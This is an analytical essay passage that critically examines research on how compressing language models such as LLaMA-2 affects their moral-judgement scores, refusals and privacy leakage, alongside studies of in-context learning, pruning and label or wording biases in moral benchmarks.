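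It is harder to show that the loss was specifically moral. The earlier version of the paper by Asante and colleagues also reports the compressed models' accuracy on ordinary language tasks, including deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. SVD scored 89.4% on this task at 70%, 73.0% at 50% and 2.4% at 30%. At 50%, the model could still classify reviews fairly well, although its zero-shot score on the moral test had collapsed. This suggests that moral judgement is more fragile than judging the tone of a review.

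Results on another task count against this view. The model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%. SVD scored 33.4% at 70%, 2.2% at 50% and 29.0% at 30%. A collapse at 50% is therefore not unique to moral questions. Lost capacity also does not easily explain the recovery at 30%, since that model had the least capacity of the three.

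The harm also does not simply increase with the amount of memory saved. *Decoding Compressed Trust* reports that 4-bit quantisation preserved a model's trustworthiness, while pruning half the weights significantly reduced it.

### The argument from refusal

Asante and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why low-rank factorisation should weaken behaviour that depends on refusing. They start from a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that a model refuses a harmful request by activating a particular pattern in its internal signals, a list of numbers called the refusal vector. They then calculate how much of this vector a layer can still produce after compression.

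A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers, the layer's input, into another, its output. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The s's are the singular values, from largest to smallest. Each v is a direction in the input and each u is a direction in the output. The first component finds how far the input points along v₁, multiplies the result by s₁, and adds that much of u₁ to the output. The other components work the same way, so every output is a mixture of the u's.

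If the layer can produce the refusal vector, which we can call f, then f is also a mixture of the u's:

f = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λᵣuᵣ

Each coefficient λₖ gives the extent of f in the direction uₖ. Compression keeps only the first r′ components, so the compressed layer can only produce mixtures of u₁ to uᵣ′. To find the mixture closest to f, let its coefficients be μ₁ to μᵣ′. The u's all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between f and the mixture is

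(λ₁ − μ₁)² + … + (λᵣ′ − μᵣ′)² + (the sum of λₖ² for k from r′ + 1 to r)

Only the bracketed differences depend on the choice of mixture. Setting each μ equal to the matching λ makes them zero, and no choice can do better. What remains is the part of the refusal vector that the compressed layer cannot produce:

squared length of the lost part = sum of λₖ² for k from r′ + 1 to r

Keeping fewer components adds more squares to this sum. Squares are never negative, so heavier compression cannot reduce the loss. Asante and colleagues infer from this that a more heavily compressed model is less likely to refuse harmful requests.

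The algebra is correct, but the size of the loss depends on the coefficients. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10, 5, 3 and 2, and compression keeps only the first two components. If the refusal vector has coefficients 5, 3, 1 and 1, its squared length is 25 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 36. Compression removes the last two terms, which are 2 of the 36, or about 6%. If the coefficients are instead 1, 1, 3 and 5, the same compression of the same matrix removes 34 of the 36, or about 94%.

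The same algebra applies to any other vector the layer produces, including one that helps with arithmetic or French grammar. To show that compression harms refusal more than other abilities, one would need evidence that the refusal vector lies mainly in the directions with small singular values.

### Which directions matter for safety

Some evidence supports that assumption. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) fine-tuned an instruction-trained Llama 3.1 model on safety examples alone, restricting the change in each weight matrix to a low rank. The directions of that change had almost no overlap with the main directions of the original weights. If such a change is also small compared with the original weights, it will have small singular values, and SVD will drop it early.

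In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result with five models from the Llama and Qwen families. They compared each model's weights before and after safety training to find the main directions in which they differed. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions.

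Maths training improved maths more when restricted to these directions than to random ones, and training on harmful answers made the models more harmful. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered much more for the harmful training than for the maths. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. The algebra of the refusal argument still holds, since a vector can matter for refusal and for other things too. But the results suggest that dropping directions important for refusal would also damage unrelated abilities. The experiments concern fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about compression.

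Low-rank approximation does not have to put refusal at special risk either. *LSSF* (2026) describes a safety method that looks for the low-rank matrix whose outputs differ least from the original matrix's on a set of harmful questions with safe replies. In the terms of the refusal argument, this favours directions in which the refusal vector has large coefficients. Plain SVD gives no special weight to harmful questions, and BASEL prioritises whatever task its user chooses.

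That priority may have affected the results. When Li and colleagues compressed the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 to a seventh of its size, BASEL solved 47% of a set of school maths problems, against 23% for SVD and around 2% for FWSVD. But on the moral test at 30%, BASEL scored 17.92% with examples, against 53.44% for SVD. The comparison is rough, because two models that keep the same percentage of the singular values can differ in size. Still, it suggests that what a compressed model loses depends on what the engineers chose to keep as well as on how much they removed.

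### Refusing a request and judging an action

A more basic problem with using the refusal argument to explain the ethics scores is that refusing less often would not make a model worse at telling wrong acts from acceptable ones. In the moral test, a model has to give a label, and a refusal is a non-answer, so a model that refuses less often should answer more items.

The original model also had little tendency to refuse. In one of the privacy tests, Asante and colleagues gave models 200 tokens from a collection of company emails to see whether they would reproduce private addresses. The 13-billion-weight base model refused 0.24% of the time, while the chat model of the same size refused 58.09% of the time. A base model has not had a chat model's further training, so it seldom refuses even before compression, and compression can't reduce its refusals by much.

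Lost refusals explain little of the rise in leaks, even where refusing is the right response. In another privacy test, the tester asked for personal details, such as phone numbers, that had appeared earlier in the conversation. Without examples, the original model refused 2.42% of these requests and revealed the details in 5.67% of cases. SVD at 70% never refused and revealed them in 47.25%. If every lost refusal had turned into a leak, that would account for only 2.4 of the 41.6 additional percentage points. Most of the increase seems to come from the compressed model answering the question more often, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of the ability to respond without examples.

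A defender of the view could adapt the argument to judgement. Suppose a layer produces a vector that makes "wrong" more likely than "not wrong" when an action is bad. By the same algebra, compression would remove part of this vector, and the model would judge less accurately. This version concerns the right task, but it does not easily explain the few-shot scores. The compressed layer uses the same weights whether or not the prompt includes examples, so a direction it has lost is missing in both cases. Yet SVD at 70% scored 11 points lower than the original model when the prompt had no examples, and about 2 points higher when it did.

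The defender might reply that demonstrations let the model reach the label in another way, such as by matching a new item to a similar one already labelled "wrong". This is possible, but then the mathematics alone no longer predicts the results. The defender would have to show that compression removes the directions needed to answer a question without examples but keeps those needed to use examples. The argument also covers only one weight matrix at a time. A language model has hundreds, and other layers may supply what one layer can no longer produce.

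### The original model as a standard of comparison

A study can show that compression removed moral judgement only if the original model showed some. Without examples, the uncompressed LLaMA-2 got 1,116 of the 2,109 items right (52.92%). Alpaca and MPT each got ten more right, possibly by repeating one label. LLaMA-2 may have done no better than a model that repeats one label, so its zero-shot score is little evidence of any judgement that compression could have destroyed.

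The weakness may come from combining a base model with a question asked without examples. Wang and colleagues measured a zero-shot score of 71.9% on the same kind of item for the chat version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights. A drop from 70% or 90% to near 50%, with nearly every item answered, would be much stronger evidence of lost judgement than a drop from 53% to 5%.

With examples, the original model scored 63.11%, which leaves more room for a loss, but two compressed models scored higher, SVD at 70% with 64.77% and FWSVD at 70% with 77.15%. These results are hard to reconcile with Asante and colleagues' summary that ethical performance only partly recovers with examples.

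To check whether the choice of test items might explain these differences, we can use the standard error of each score, which measures how much the score would typically vary across random samples of similar items. For a proportion p on n items, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. On 2,109 items, a score of 77.15% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and a score of 63.11% has one of about 1.05. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 points.

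The FWSVD model's lead of 14 points is about ten times its standard error, so the sampling of items does not explain it. SVD's lead at 70% is 1.7 points, which is only slightly larger than its standard error and could easily be chance. At 50%, SVD's few-shot score is 6.4 points below the original model's, or about four standard errors, which supports the view that compression does harm at that level. These standard errors are approximate because all the models answered the same items. They also don't account for the choice and order of demonstrations, which could shift a model's answers to many items at once.

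In the earlier version of the paper, Asante and colleagues suggested that compressed models can beat the original because large models tend to be misled by accidental features of a few-shot prompt, such as the order of the examples, and compression removes some of the fragile directions responsible. They cautioned that a higher score for this reason does not make a model's reasoning more ethical. If they are right, the original model's few-shot score understates its ability, and comparing the two models measures their sensitivity to the prompt as well as their judgement.

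The explanation originally addressed a much larger gap. The earlier version gave the uncompressed model's few-shot accuracy as 1.84%, compared with 63.11% in the current version. SVD at 30% rose from 8.30% to 53.44%, while FWSVD at 70% hardly changed, from 77.10% to 77.15%. Either the testing procedure or the models must have changed between the versions. The 61-point change in the uncompressed model's score is a reason to be cautious about any explanation that depends on the exact gap between two models.

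The earlier version also gives FWSVD at 70% a zero-shot score of 0.90%. Adding examples to the prompt therefore took the same compressed model from almost no correct answers to more than three quarters correct. Compression may well have damaged its ability to answer questions without examples, but it had not removed everything the model needed to match the labels.

### Compression and fine-tuning together

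The compressed models may also differ from the original in their training. In the work that introduced BASEL, Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on maths or programming, compressed it, then fine-tuned it again. If Asante and colleagues did the same, some of the changes they found may come from fine-tuning.

Their privacy results suggest that they followed at least part of this procedure. One table compares the compressed models with an uncompressed model labelled "Base 13B", which leaked private information 3.99% of the time. Another table gives a leakage rate of 1.91% for the ordinary base model and 3.99% for a version fine-tuned on maths. The other figures for "Base 13B" also match the maths version. In the earlier version of the paper, the same substitution appears in the results on ordinary language tasks. They most likely compressed the maths version in these tests and used it as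 the baseline.

Fine-tuning on maths can change scores on other tasks by as much as compression does. It lowered the uncompressed model's accuracy on film reviews from 92.85% to 52.00%, and raised its accuracy from 17.89% to 50.30% on the test of whether one sentence follows from another. Maths training could also explain why the compressed models revealed personal details on request so much more often, since it gives a model practice in answering questions directly.

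If the ethics baseline is the ordinary base model, maths training may have caused part of the fall in zero-shot accuracy. If the baseline is the maths version, that training may have lowered the starting score of 52.92%. Plain SVD needs no task data, so researchers could separate the effect of compression from that of maths training by applying SVD to the ordinary base model and testing the result without further tuning.

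## The view that the judgement survives and examples bring it out

A compressed model may fail a moral question because it can no longer work out what task it has been given. On this view, compression first damages the model's ability to follow an instruction without examples, while its knowledge of which acts people call wrong stays usable. Examples show the model what the task is, and it then applies that knowledge. Zero-shot scores should therefore fall well before few-shot scores do, as they mostly did when Asante and colleagues compressed LLaMA-2. Whether the examples are labelled correctly should also matter little, because they only have to identify the task.

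One of the privacy tests by Asante and colleagues fits this view. The model compressed with SVD at 70% never refused to reveal personal details when the prompt had no examples. When the prompt included examples of refusals, it refused 48.96% of the time, almost as often as the uncompressed model given the same examples (49.33%). But it also leaked the details in 23.63% of cases, against 3.33% for the uncompressed model, and the model compressed with BASEL at 70% refused only 8.88% of the time. A model can also copy a refusal from the prompt without recognising that the request calls for one.

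In a third version of the test, the examples showed the model giving the details away. Most compressed models then leaked less than the original, by up to four percentage points. Asante and colleagues suggest that compression had disrupted instruction following, so the models imitated the examples less closely. If so, compression also harms a model's ability to use examples, and this view depends on that ability staying intact.

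### What demonstrations supply

In the earlier example, the four demonstrations before the cat item show the permitted labels, "wrong" and "not wrong", and a format in which the label follows "this is". They also show the kind of input to expect, a one-sentence account of something the narrator did. Finally, they show the mapping from input to label: reading out love letters is wrong, and giving up a seat is not. Only this mapping gives the model information about morality.

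In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) altered these ingredients one at a time. They tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 datasets. The datasets included hate speech detection but no moral judgement benchmark. Most prompts had 16 demonstrations.

| Ingredient | How Min and colleagues removed it | Effect on the score |
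|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Gave each demonstration a random label | Fell by 0 to 5 points |
| Kind of input | Replaced the texts with unrelated sentences | Fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups |
| Permitted labels | Used random English words as labels | Fell by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels from texts |
| Format | Left the labels out | Worse than using random English words |

Demonstrations helped even when all their labels were wrong. In three of four comparisons, they kept between 92% and 100% of the gain from correct demonstrations. In the fourth, which tested GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, on classification tasks, performance dropped by nearly 10% but was still better than with no demonstrations. These models must have got most of their answers from somewhere other than the labels in the prompt.

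The evidence is weaker than the averages make it look. Min and colleagues note that several models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets when predicting labels directly. Random labels can hardly lower a score that is already at chance. The model that lost least, between 0.1 and 0.9 points, had been specially trained to use demonstrations, and Min and colleagues think this training led it to ignore the mapping from inputs to labels.

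### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways a model can use demonstrations. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the texts and labels, then applies knowledge from training. In task learning, it learns a new mapping from how the demonstrations pair texts with labels. The view that judgement survives compression relies on task recognition.

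Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning by changing the labels in the example pairs. With random labels, the pairs contain no useful information, so any score above chance must come from task recognition. To measure task learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with abstract symbols, usually numbers, which they reassigned for each prompt. In a moral version, "0" might mean "wrong" in one prompt and "not wrong" in the next, and the model could work out which only from the pairs.

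The experiments compared random labels, abstract labels and correct ordinary labels on 16 classification datasets, some of them about toxic language. They used models from three families, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, scores stayed roughly flat as model size or the number of demonstrations increased, and even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steeply. Given 16 demonstrations, the 66-billion-parameter OPT model and the largest GPT-3 model did as well with abstract labels as with correct ordinary ones.

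If small models mainly recognise tasks, a compressed model's few-shot score is also more likely to come from recognition than from learning. But a compressed model started out large and may keep some of a large model's ability to learn from examples. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and learning from examples compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

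Abstract labels do not isolate task learning perfectly because, as Pan and colleagues point out, a model might connect the new symbols to concepts it already has. After a few pairs, it could infer that "0" means "wrong" and then classify the next act from stored knowledge, having learned only the meaning of the labels from the demonstrations.

### What happens when the labels are reversed

Reversing the labels in the prompt, so that every bad act is labelled "not wrong" and every acceptable act "wrong", makes the demonstrations conflict with the model's stored knowledge. A model that uses the demonstrations only to recognise the task will keep giving the usual verdicts, while one that learns the mapping will give the opposite verdicts and score below 50% against the true labels.

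Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tried this on six two-way tasks, including hate speech detection, with 32 demonstrations per prompt. Small models mostly kept their usual answers. The average score of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it mostly followed the reversed labels. GPT-3 fell only to about chance, even at 175 billion weights, so size was not the only factor. Instruction training made Google's PaLM models less likely to follow reversed labels. The original versions' scores fell as low as 31%, but those of the instruction-trained versions did not fall clearly below chance.

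Later results weaken the claim that small models ignore the labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that reversing the labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight newer models with one to 12 billion weights, including the eight-billion-weight instruction-trained Llama 3.1. The table gives that model's accuracy in per cent on three of the eight datasets, excluding non-answers.

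| Task | No demonstrations | Eight correct demonstrations | Eight reversed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 66.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
| Judging film reviews | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| Spotting duplicate questions | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |

The duplicate-question result is what we would expect if examples bring out knowledge that an instruction alone does not. The model scored below 50% without demonstrations, and eight demonstrations raised its score by 31 points even though every label was wrong, so they cannot have taught it the correct mapping. But if one label is more common in the dataset, part of the rise may come from the model choosing that label more often.

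The result for film reviews was the opposite. Reversing the labels lowered the model's score by 43 points, so the model was using the pairs. But it did not adopt the reversed mapping, which would have brought its score close to 10%. Hate speech detection, the task in this set closest to moral judgement, fell in between. Correct demonstrations barely raised the score, and reversed ones lowered it by about 13 points.

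Krishna Kumar concludes that demonstrations refine what a model has already learned and cannot redefine its labels. The main support is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which no answer can do, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures are better evidence, and they show that the labels' influence varies a great deal by task.

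### What pruning spares

These experiments used uncompressed models, so the view also needs evidence that models can still use a prompt after compression. The best-known evidence comes from two 2023 pruning studies of models that are now old.

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned models from the OPT, LLaMA and Pythia families and measured what share of the weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value. When the models had to recall facts from training, the limit was 30% on one set of trivia questions and 40% on another. When the prompt contained a text with the answer, the limit rose to 50–60%. It reached 70% when the text gave a made-up answer that contradicted the facts, so the model had to rely on the prompt.

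Jin and colleagues also tested task learning without help from stored knowledge. They gave the models 32 lists of four whole numbers, each labelled according to a hidden rule, and asked for the label of a new list. The rules included linear formulas and small decision trees. The models stayed within the 5% limit until pruning had removed 60% to 70% of their weights.

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, found a similar order in Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA. Its recall of facts broke down once pruning had removed 30% to 35% of its weights. When the prompt supplied a relevant text, the seven-billion-weight version stayed within 5% of its original accuracy up to about 40% pruning, and the 13-billion-weight version up to about 50%. The abstract calls pruned models robust at retrieval and summarisation beyond 50%, somewhat above these limits. GPT-4 also graded the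 pruned models' summaries of news stories. Quality held up well overall but dropped more sharply for long stories, which could matter for a long prompt, such as one with 32 demonstrations.

Answers to open-ended instructions stayed within the limit only up to about 25%. The view predicts this order, in which the ability to follow instructions fails before the ability to use supplied material. But Jaiswal and colleagues note that those answers also required stored knowledge, so the test does not show whether the models had lost that knowledge or the ability to follow instructions.

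Together, the pruning studies explain why few-shot scores might survive compression, but they do not support the view that moral knowledge survives too. Recall of facts, the ability most like stored knowledge of norms, failed first, while the ability to learn a new rule from examples lasted longest. A pruned model that can learn an arbitrary rule about numbers from 32 examples might learn when to answer "wrong" or "not wrong" in the same way.

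A defender can reply that moral norms may survive heavier pruning than trivia does. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of weights needed to store facts grows with the number of independent facts. The easy cases in ETHICS rest on a few norms, such as not stealing and not lying, that appear throughout the training text. Storing these norms may take fewer weights than storing thousands of names and dates. The reply is plausible, but neither study tested moral judgement, so any conclusion about it drawn from their results, for or against this view, is an inference.

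### Tests on newer models

Newer studies do not always find that knowledge fails early. When von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 with Wanda in 2026, the model kept 83.66% of its performance on knowledge benchmarks but only 40.15% on reasoning. Jin and colleagues' results may differ partly because their tests required the model to write the exact answer.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, compared writing an answer with selecting one. They pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested it on reading questions in nine languages, using only the questions that the original model could answer both in its own words and by choosing among four options. After pruning, the model could still choose the right option but no longer write the answer for 39% of these questions in Swahili and 12% in English. In such cases the first token of the correct answer had typically dropped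 from first place to third or fourth among the model's predictions, so pruning had made the answer less likely without removing it.

Adding one solved example to the prompt then narrowed the gap between the original and the pruned model from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic, but only from 10.0 to 7.5 in Bengali. This narrowing is the closest parallel in recent work to the recovery on the moral test.

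Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the example may have helped by showing the expected style of answer. In one of their cases, for example, the original model gave the date of the Azores' discovery as "Around 1427", and the pruned model gave "the 15th century". The researchers count the second answer as an error, but it is true and only less precise. An example with a short, exact answer could prompt the pruned model to be more precise without restoring any knowledge.

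Two differences limit the comparison with moral judgement. First, each prompt included a passage to answer from, so the model did not have to rely on stored knowledge, whereas an ETHICS item does not contain its own verdict. Second, a zero-shot moral prompt names both permitted labels. When Wen and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, pruning did about half as much damage as when the model had to answer without the list. If pruning does its damage by moving answers down the model's ranking, scores should therefore drop less on a moral test than on open questions.

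The result also depends on the model. Qwen3 models smaller than eight billion weights also lost the ability to choose the right option, which looks more like lost knowledge. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, did not follow this pattern, so size alone does not determine the result. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that large models are safer. It tested models after damage to the parts that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence, and found that larger models made up for a smaller share of the loss.

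Quantisation can also affect how a model formats its answers. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that some quantised Qwen models still produced answers that a lenient scorer could find, but less often in the required form. A strict parser would record this as a loss of ability in those models, although much of the loss was in presentation.

### Whether examples reveal a judgement or teach it

The main objection to this view is that demonstrations may supply the judgement they seem to reveal. They usually come from the same dataset as the test items, so a model that had lost its moral knowledge could still score well by comparing each new act with the labelled ones. Asante and colleagues report few-shot scores only for demonstrations meant to guide the model's judgement, and those scores would rise whether or not the model had kept its moral knowledge.

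Changing the labels could tell the explanations apart. A tester would give a compressed model the same moral items several times, with correct, random and reversed labels in the demonstrations. Suppose it scores 80% with correct labels on a test with equal numbers of "wrong" and "not wrong" items. In the two pure cases, its scores would be:

| Labels in the demonstrations | If examples only bring out stored judgement | If examples teach the whole mapping |
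|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 80% |
| Random | 80% | 50% |
| Reversed | 80% | 20% |

A real model would probably fall between these columns. If it followed the demonstrations on a quarter of the items and its stored judgement on the rest, with the same accuracy for both, it would score 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 50 = 72.5% with random labels and 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65% with reversed ones. In general, if it follows the demonstrations on a share t of the items, reversing the labels lowers its score by 60t points.

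This calculation assumes that wrong labels shift a model's answers towards those labels without making the answers more random. Llama 3.1's score of 47.4% on film reviews could mean that it followed the reversed labels about half the time, or that the conflict made its answers close to random. Random labels conflict less with what a model has learned, because about half of them are right, so they are a fairer test of whether stored judgement survives, provided the tester averages over many random draws.

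The tester must also run this test on the original model, since it too may learn part of the mapping from the prompt. If replacing correct labels with random ones lowers both models' scores by about five points, compression has not made the model more dependent on correct labels. If it lowers the original's score by five points and the compressed model's by 25, most of the compressed model's apparent judgement comes from the demonstrations. The tester would also have to report coverage for each condition, since even randomly labelled examples can raise it. None of the studies described here ran this comparison on a compressed model with moral labels.

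## The view that wording and examples produce much of the score

Changing only the labels on the answer options can lower an uncompressed model's score on a moral test by 38 points. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave the seven-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 easy choices between a self-driving car killing a group of people and sparing them. The model chose correctly 90.9% of the time when the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", but 53.0% of the time when they were labelled "(A)" and "(B)".

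A third view of the compression results, based on effects like this one, is that much of a moral score may come from the labels, their order and the wording of the question, and little from the act described. Compression could then change which answer a model favours without changing its judgement, and examples could change the answer back. If this view is right, scores should change when a tester rewords a question but keeps its meaning, and a model should favour one label even when the prompt contains nothing to judge.

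### Three biases towards particular labels

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others as positive or negative. Changing the order of the four reviews could move its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. They traced this instability to three biases that made GPT-3 strongly favour some labels over others.

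Majority label bias is a model's tendency to favour the label that occurs most often among the demonstrations. If three of four demonstrations end in "wrong", the model is more likely to write "wrong" after the next item, whatever that item describes. A single demonstration is the extreme case, because the prompt shows only one label. On a task with 14 topics, the small GPT-3 scored 36.0% without demonstrations and 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues attribute such drops to the model repeating the label in the prompt.

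Recency bias is the tendency to answer with the label nearest the end of the prompt. When three positive reviews came before one negative review in the prompt, the model called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half of them were positive.

Common token bias is a model's tendency to answer with words that are frequent in its training text, even when the prompt contains no examples. On the 14-topic task, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the dataset contained equal numbers of both. In a moral test, a model might favour "wrong" because that word often follows "this is" in ordinary writing.

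Common token bias can affect zero-shot prompts, while few-shot prompts are also subject to majority label bias and recency bias. Demonstrations can therefore raise or lower a moral score without changing how well the model tells bad acts from acceptable ones. It is less clear how strongly this applies to newer models or to moral questions, which Zhao and colleagues did not test. On film reviews, the largest GPT-3 was already much steadier than the small version. With four demonstrations, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across different sets of examples, compared with 10.2 for the small version.

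### Measuring the preference on an empty input

These biases often amount to a constant preference for one label, which a tester can measure and remove. Zhao and colleagues replace the test item with content-free text, such as "N/A", and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. They assume an unbiased model would give every label the same probability on this input. For a real item, they divide each label's probability by its probability on the content-free text, then choose the label with the largest result.

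Suppose a model gives the probabilities below, counting only the two permitted labels.

| Input | "Wrong" | "Not wrong" | After division | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | 75% | 25% | 1.00 and 1.00 | 50% and 50% |
| "I used my sister's umbrella after she said I could." | 60% | 40% | 0.80 and 1.60 | 33% and 67% |
| "I let down my neighbour's tyres because his dog barked." | 95% | 5% | 1.27 and 0.20 | 86% and 14% |

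Without the correction, the model labels using the umbrella "wrong". But it gives "wrong" an even higher probability when it has nothing to judge, so the umbrella item made "wrong" less likely. The correction changes that verdict to "not wrong" and leaves the one about the tyres unchanged. In effect, the tester now records "wrong" only when the model gives it a probability above 75%, instead of the usual 50%.

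With eight demonstrations, the correction raised the small GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 54.0% to 82.0%. The largest version's accuracy barely changed, from 95.6% to 95.3%. A model can therefore score near chance even when it has a good ability to tell two classes apart. The uncompressed LLaMA-2 in Asante and colleagues' study scored 52.92% on moral items without examples, and the same correction might reveal a better ability to judge them. If the correction also brought the compressed models up to the original's level, compression would mainly have changed their label preferences.

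However, label preferences cannot explain the lowest scores, because a model that always gave the same label would score about 50%. The two most heavily compressed SVD models scored 12.84% and 5.01%.

The correction is also less suitable for moral tests than for film reviews. In ETHICS, "not wrong" covers everything that is not clearly wrong, and an empty input describes nothing wrong. A model that answers "not wrong" to "N/A" may be applying the definition correctly, and the correction would then push its other verdicts towards "wrong". The correction's effect also depends on which empty text is used. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% when the empty text was "the" and 79.4% when it was "the man."

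### Moral questions in several forms

Scherrer and colleagues built a check for format effects into MoralChoice. For each scenario, they ask the model in three ways: to answer "A" or "B", to repeat its preferred action word for word, and to say "yes" or "no" to whether it prefers one action to the other. They use each form twice, swapping the order of the two actions, which makes six prompts per scenario.

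It takes several prompts to tell an undecided model from an inconsistent one. In the case of the colleague's scraped car, one model might choose to tell her in half of its runs, whichever option comes first. Another might always answer "A", and so choose to tell her when that option comes first and to hide the scrape when hiding it comes first. Averaged over both orders, each model chooses to tell her half the time, but only the first is undecided. The second is certain on each prompt but inconsistent between them, because its choice depends entirely on the order of the options.

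Several models, including four early OpenAI models and one from Cohere, were sensitive to the order of the actions in all three forms. Most models were also less certain when the question asked for "yes" or "no". Most models still usually chose the better action in the low-ambiguity scenarios. To prevent refusals, Scherrer and colleagues told the models not to begin with "I cannot", which led some of the smaller models to begin with those words, often followed by random text.

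Oh and Demberg found much larger effects on dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. They wrote each dilemma in 16 forms that differed in labels, order, punctuation or a few words, and did the same with easy choices, where one option kills a group and the other spares it. The table gives their results as percentages.

| Model | Dilemmas: same choice in all 16 forms | Easy choices: right in all 16 forms | Easy choices: average accuracy with "Case 1" and "Case 2" | Easy choices: average accuracy with "(A)" and "(B)" |
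|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion weights | 0 | 4.03 | 89.50 | 51.30 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.01 | 27.35 | 88.35 | 81.47 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 1.28 | 22.85 | 94.26 | 90.94 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 12.61 | 64.52 | 99.35 | 94.12 |

The largest model got nearly all the easy choices right, so its inconsistency on dilemmas was not mainly a failure to follow instructions. Oh and Demberg conclude that it could not reason reliably about conflicting values. The results also fit a weaker conclusion, that a small change in the form of the prompt may decide a model's answer when it favours neither option strongly.

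Llama 2's accuracy on easy choices rose from 53.0% to 92.7% when the prompt printed option "(B)" before option "(A)". The model could therefore tell killing from sparing, and its low scores on most of the lettered prompts came from its strong tendency to answer "(B)".

An unbalanced set of questions can make a model's preference for one answer label look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg examined dilemmas generated by a program that Takemoto had written for an earlier study. In one set, choosing "Case 1" counted as favouring the old over the young 6,385 times and the young over the old 2,071 times. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to value older people more. When Oh and Demberg balanced the set, some models no longer showed clear preferences on several of the characteristics that varied between dilemmas.

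### Answering "no" and doing nothing

Chat models also tend to favour particular words in their answers. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One question asks whether you would leave the call to help, and another asks whether you would stay on it instead, so answering "no" to both is a contradiction.

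In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people's and models' answers to moral dilemmas. They first gave 13 dilemmas to 285 people in the United States and to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, which is an omission bias. Unlike people, the models also showed a yes–no bias, in that they tended to answer "no" even when the opposite wording made "yes" the equivalent answer. Both biases persisted when Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas, and again when they used everyday quarrels adapted from Reddit.

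Their last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had both biases, while the base version and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. Chat training seems to cause or strengthen these biases. The biases probably don't explain Asante and colleagues' results, because that study used a base model, but they could affect tests of compressed chat models.

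To separate a model's moral preference from its preference for a word, a tester has to ask both versions of the question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, does this with two simple formulas. In the roommate example, let p₁ be the share of runs in which the model chooses to help when "yes" means helping, and p₂ the share when "no" means helping. Then

stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

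bias = p₁ − p₂

The stance and the bias both range from −1 to 1. If p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.9, the stance is 0.4, a moderate preference for helping, and the bias is −0.4, a tendency to answer "no". Someone who asked only the first version would conclude that the model had no preference.

Huang also reversed the order of the two words, because an apparent bias towards "no" may partly be a bias towards the option printed last. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first and −0.49 when "no" came first. The word itself accounted for −0.70 in both cases, while its position contributed −0.21 in the first and +0.21 in the second.

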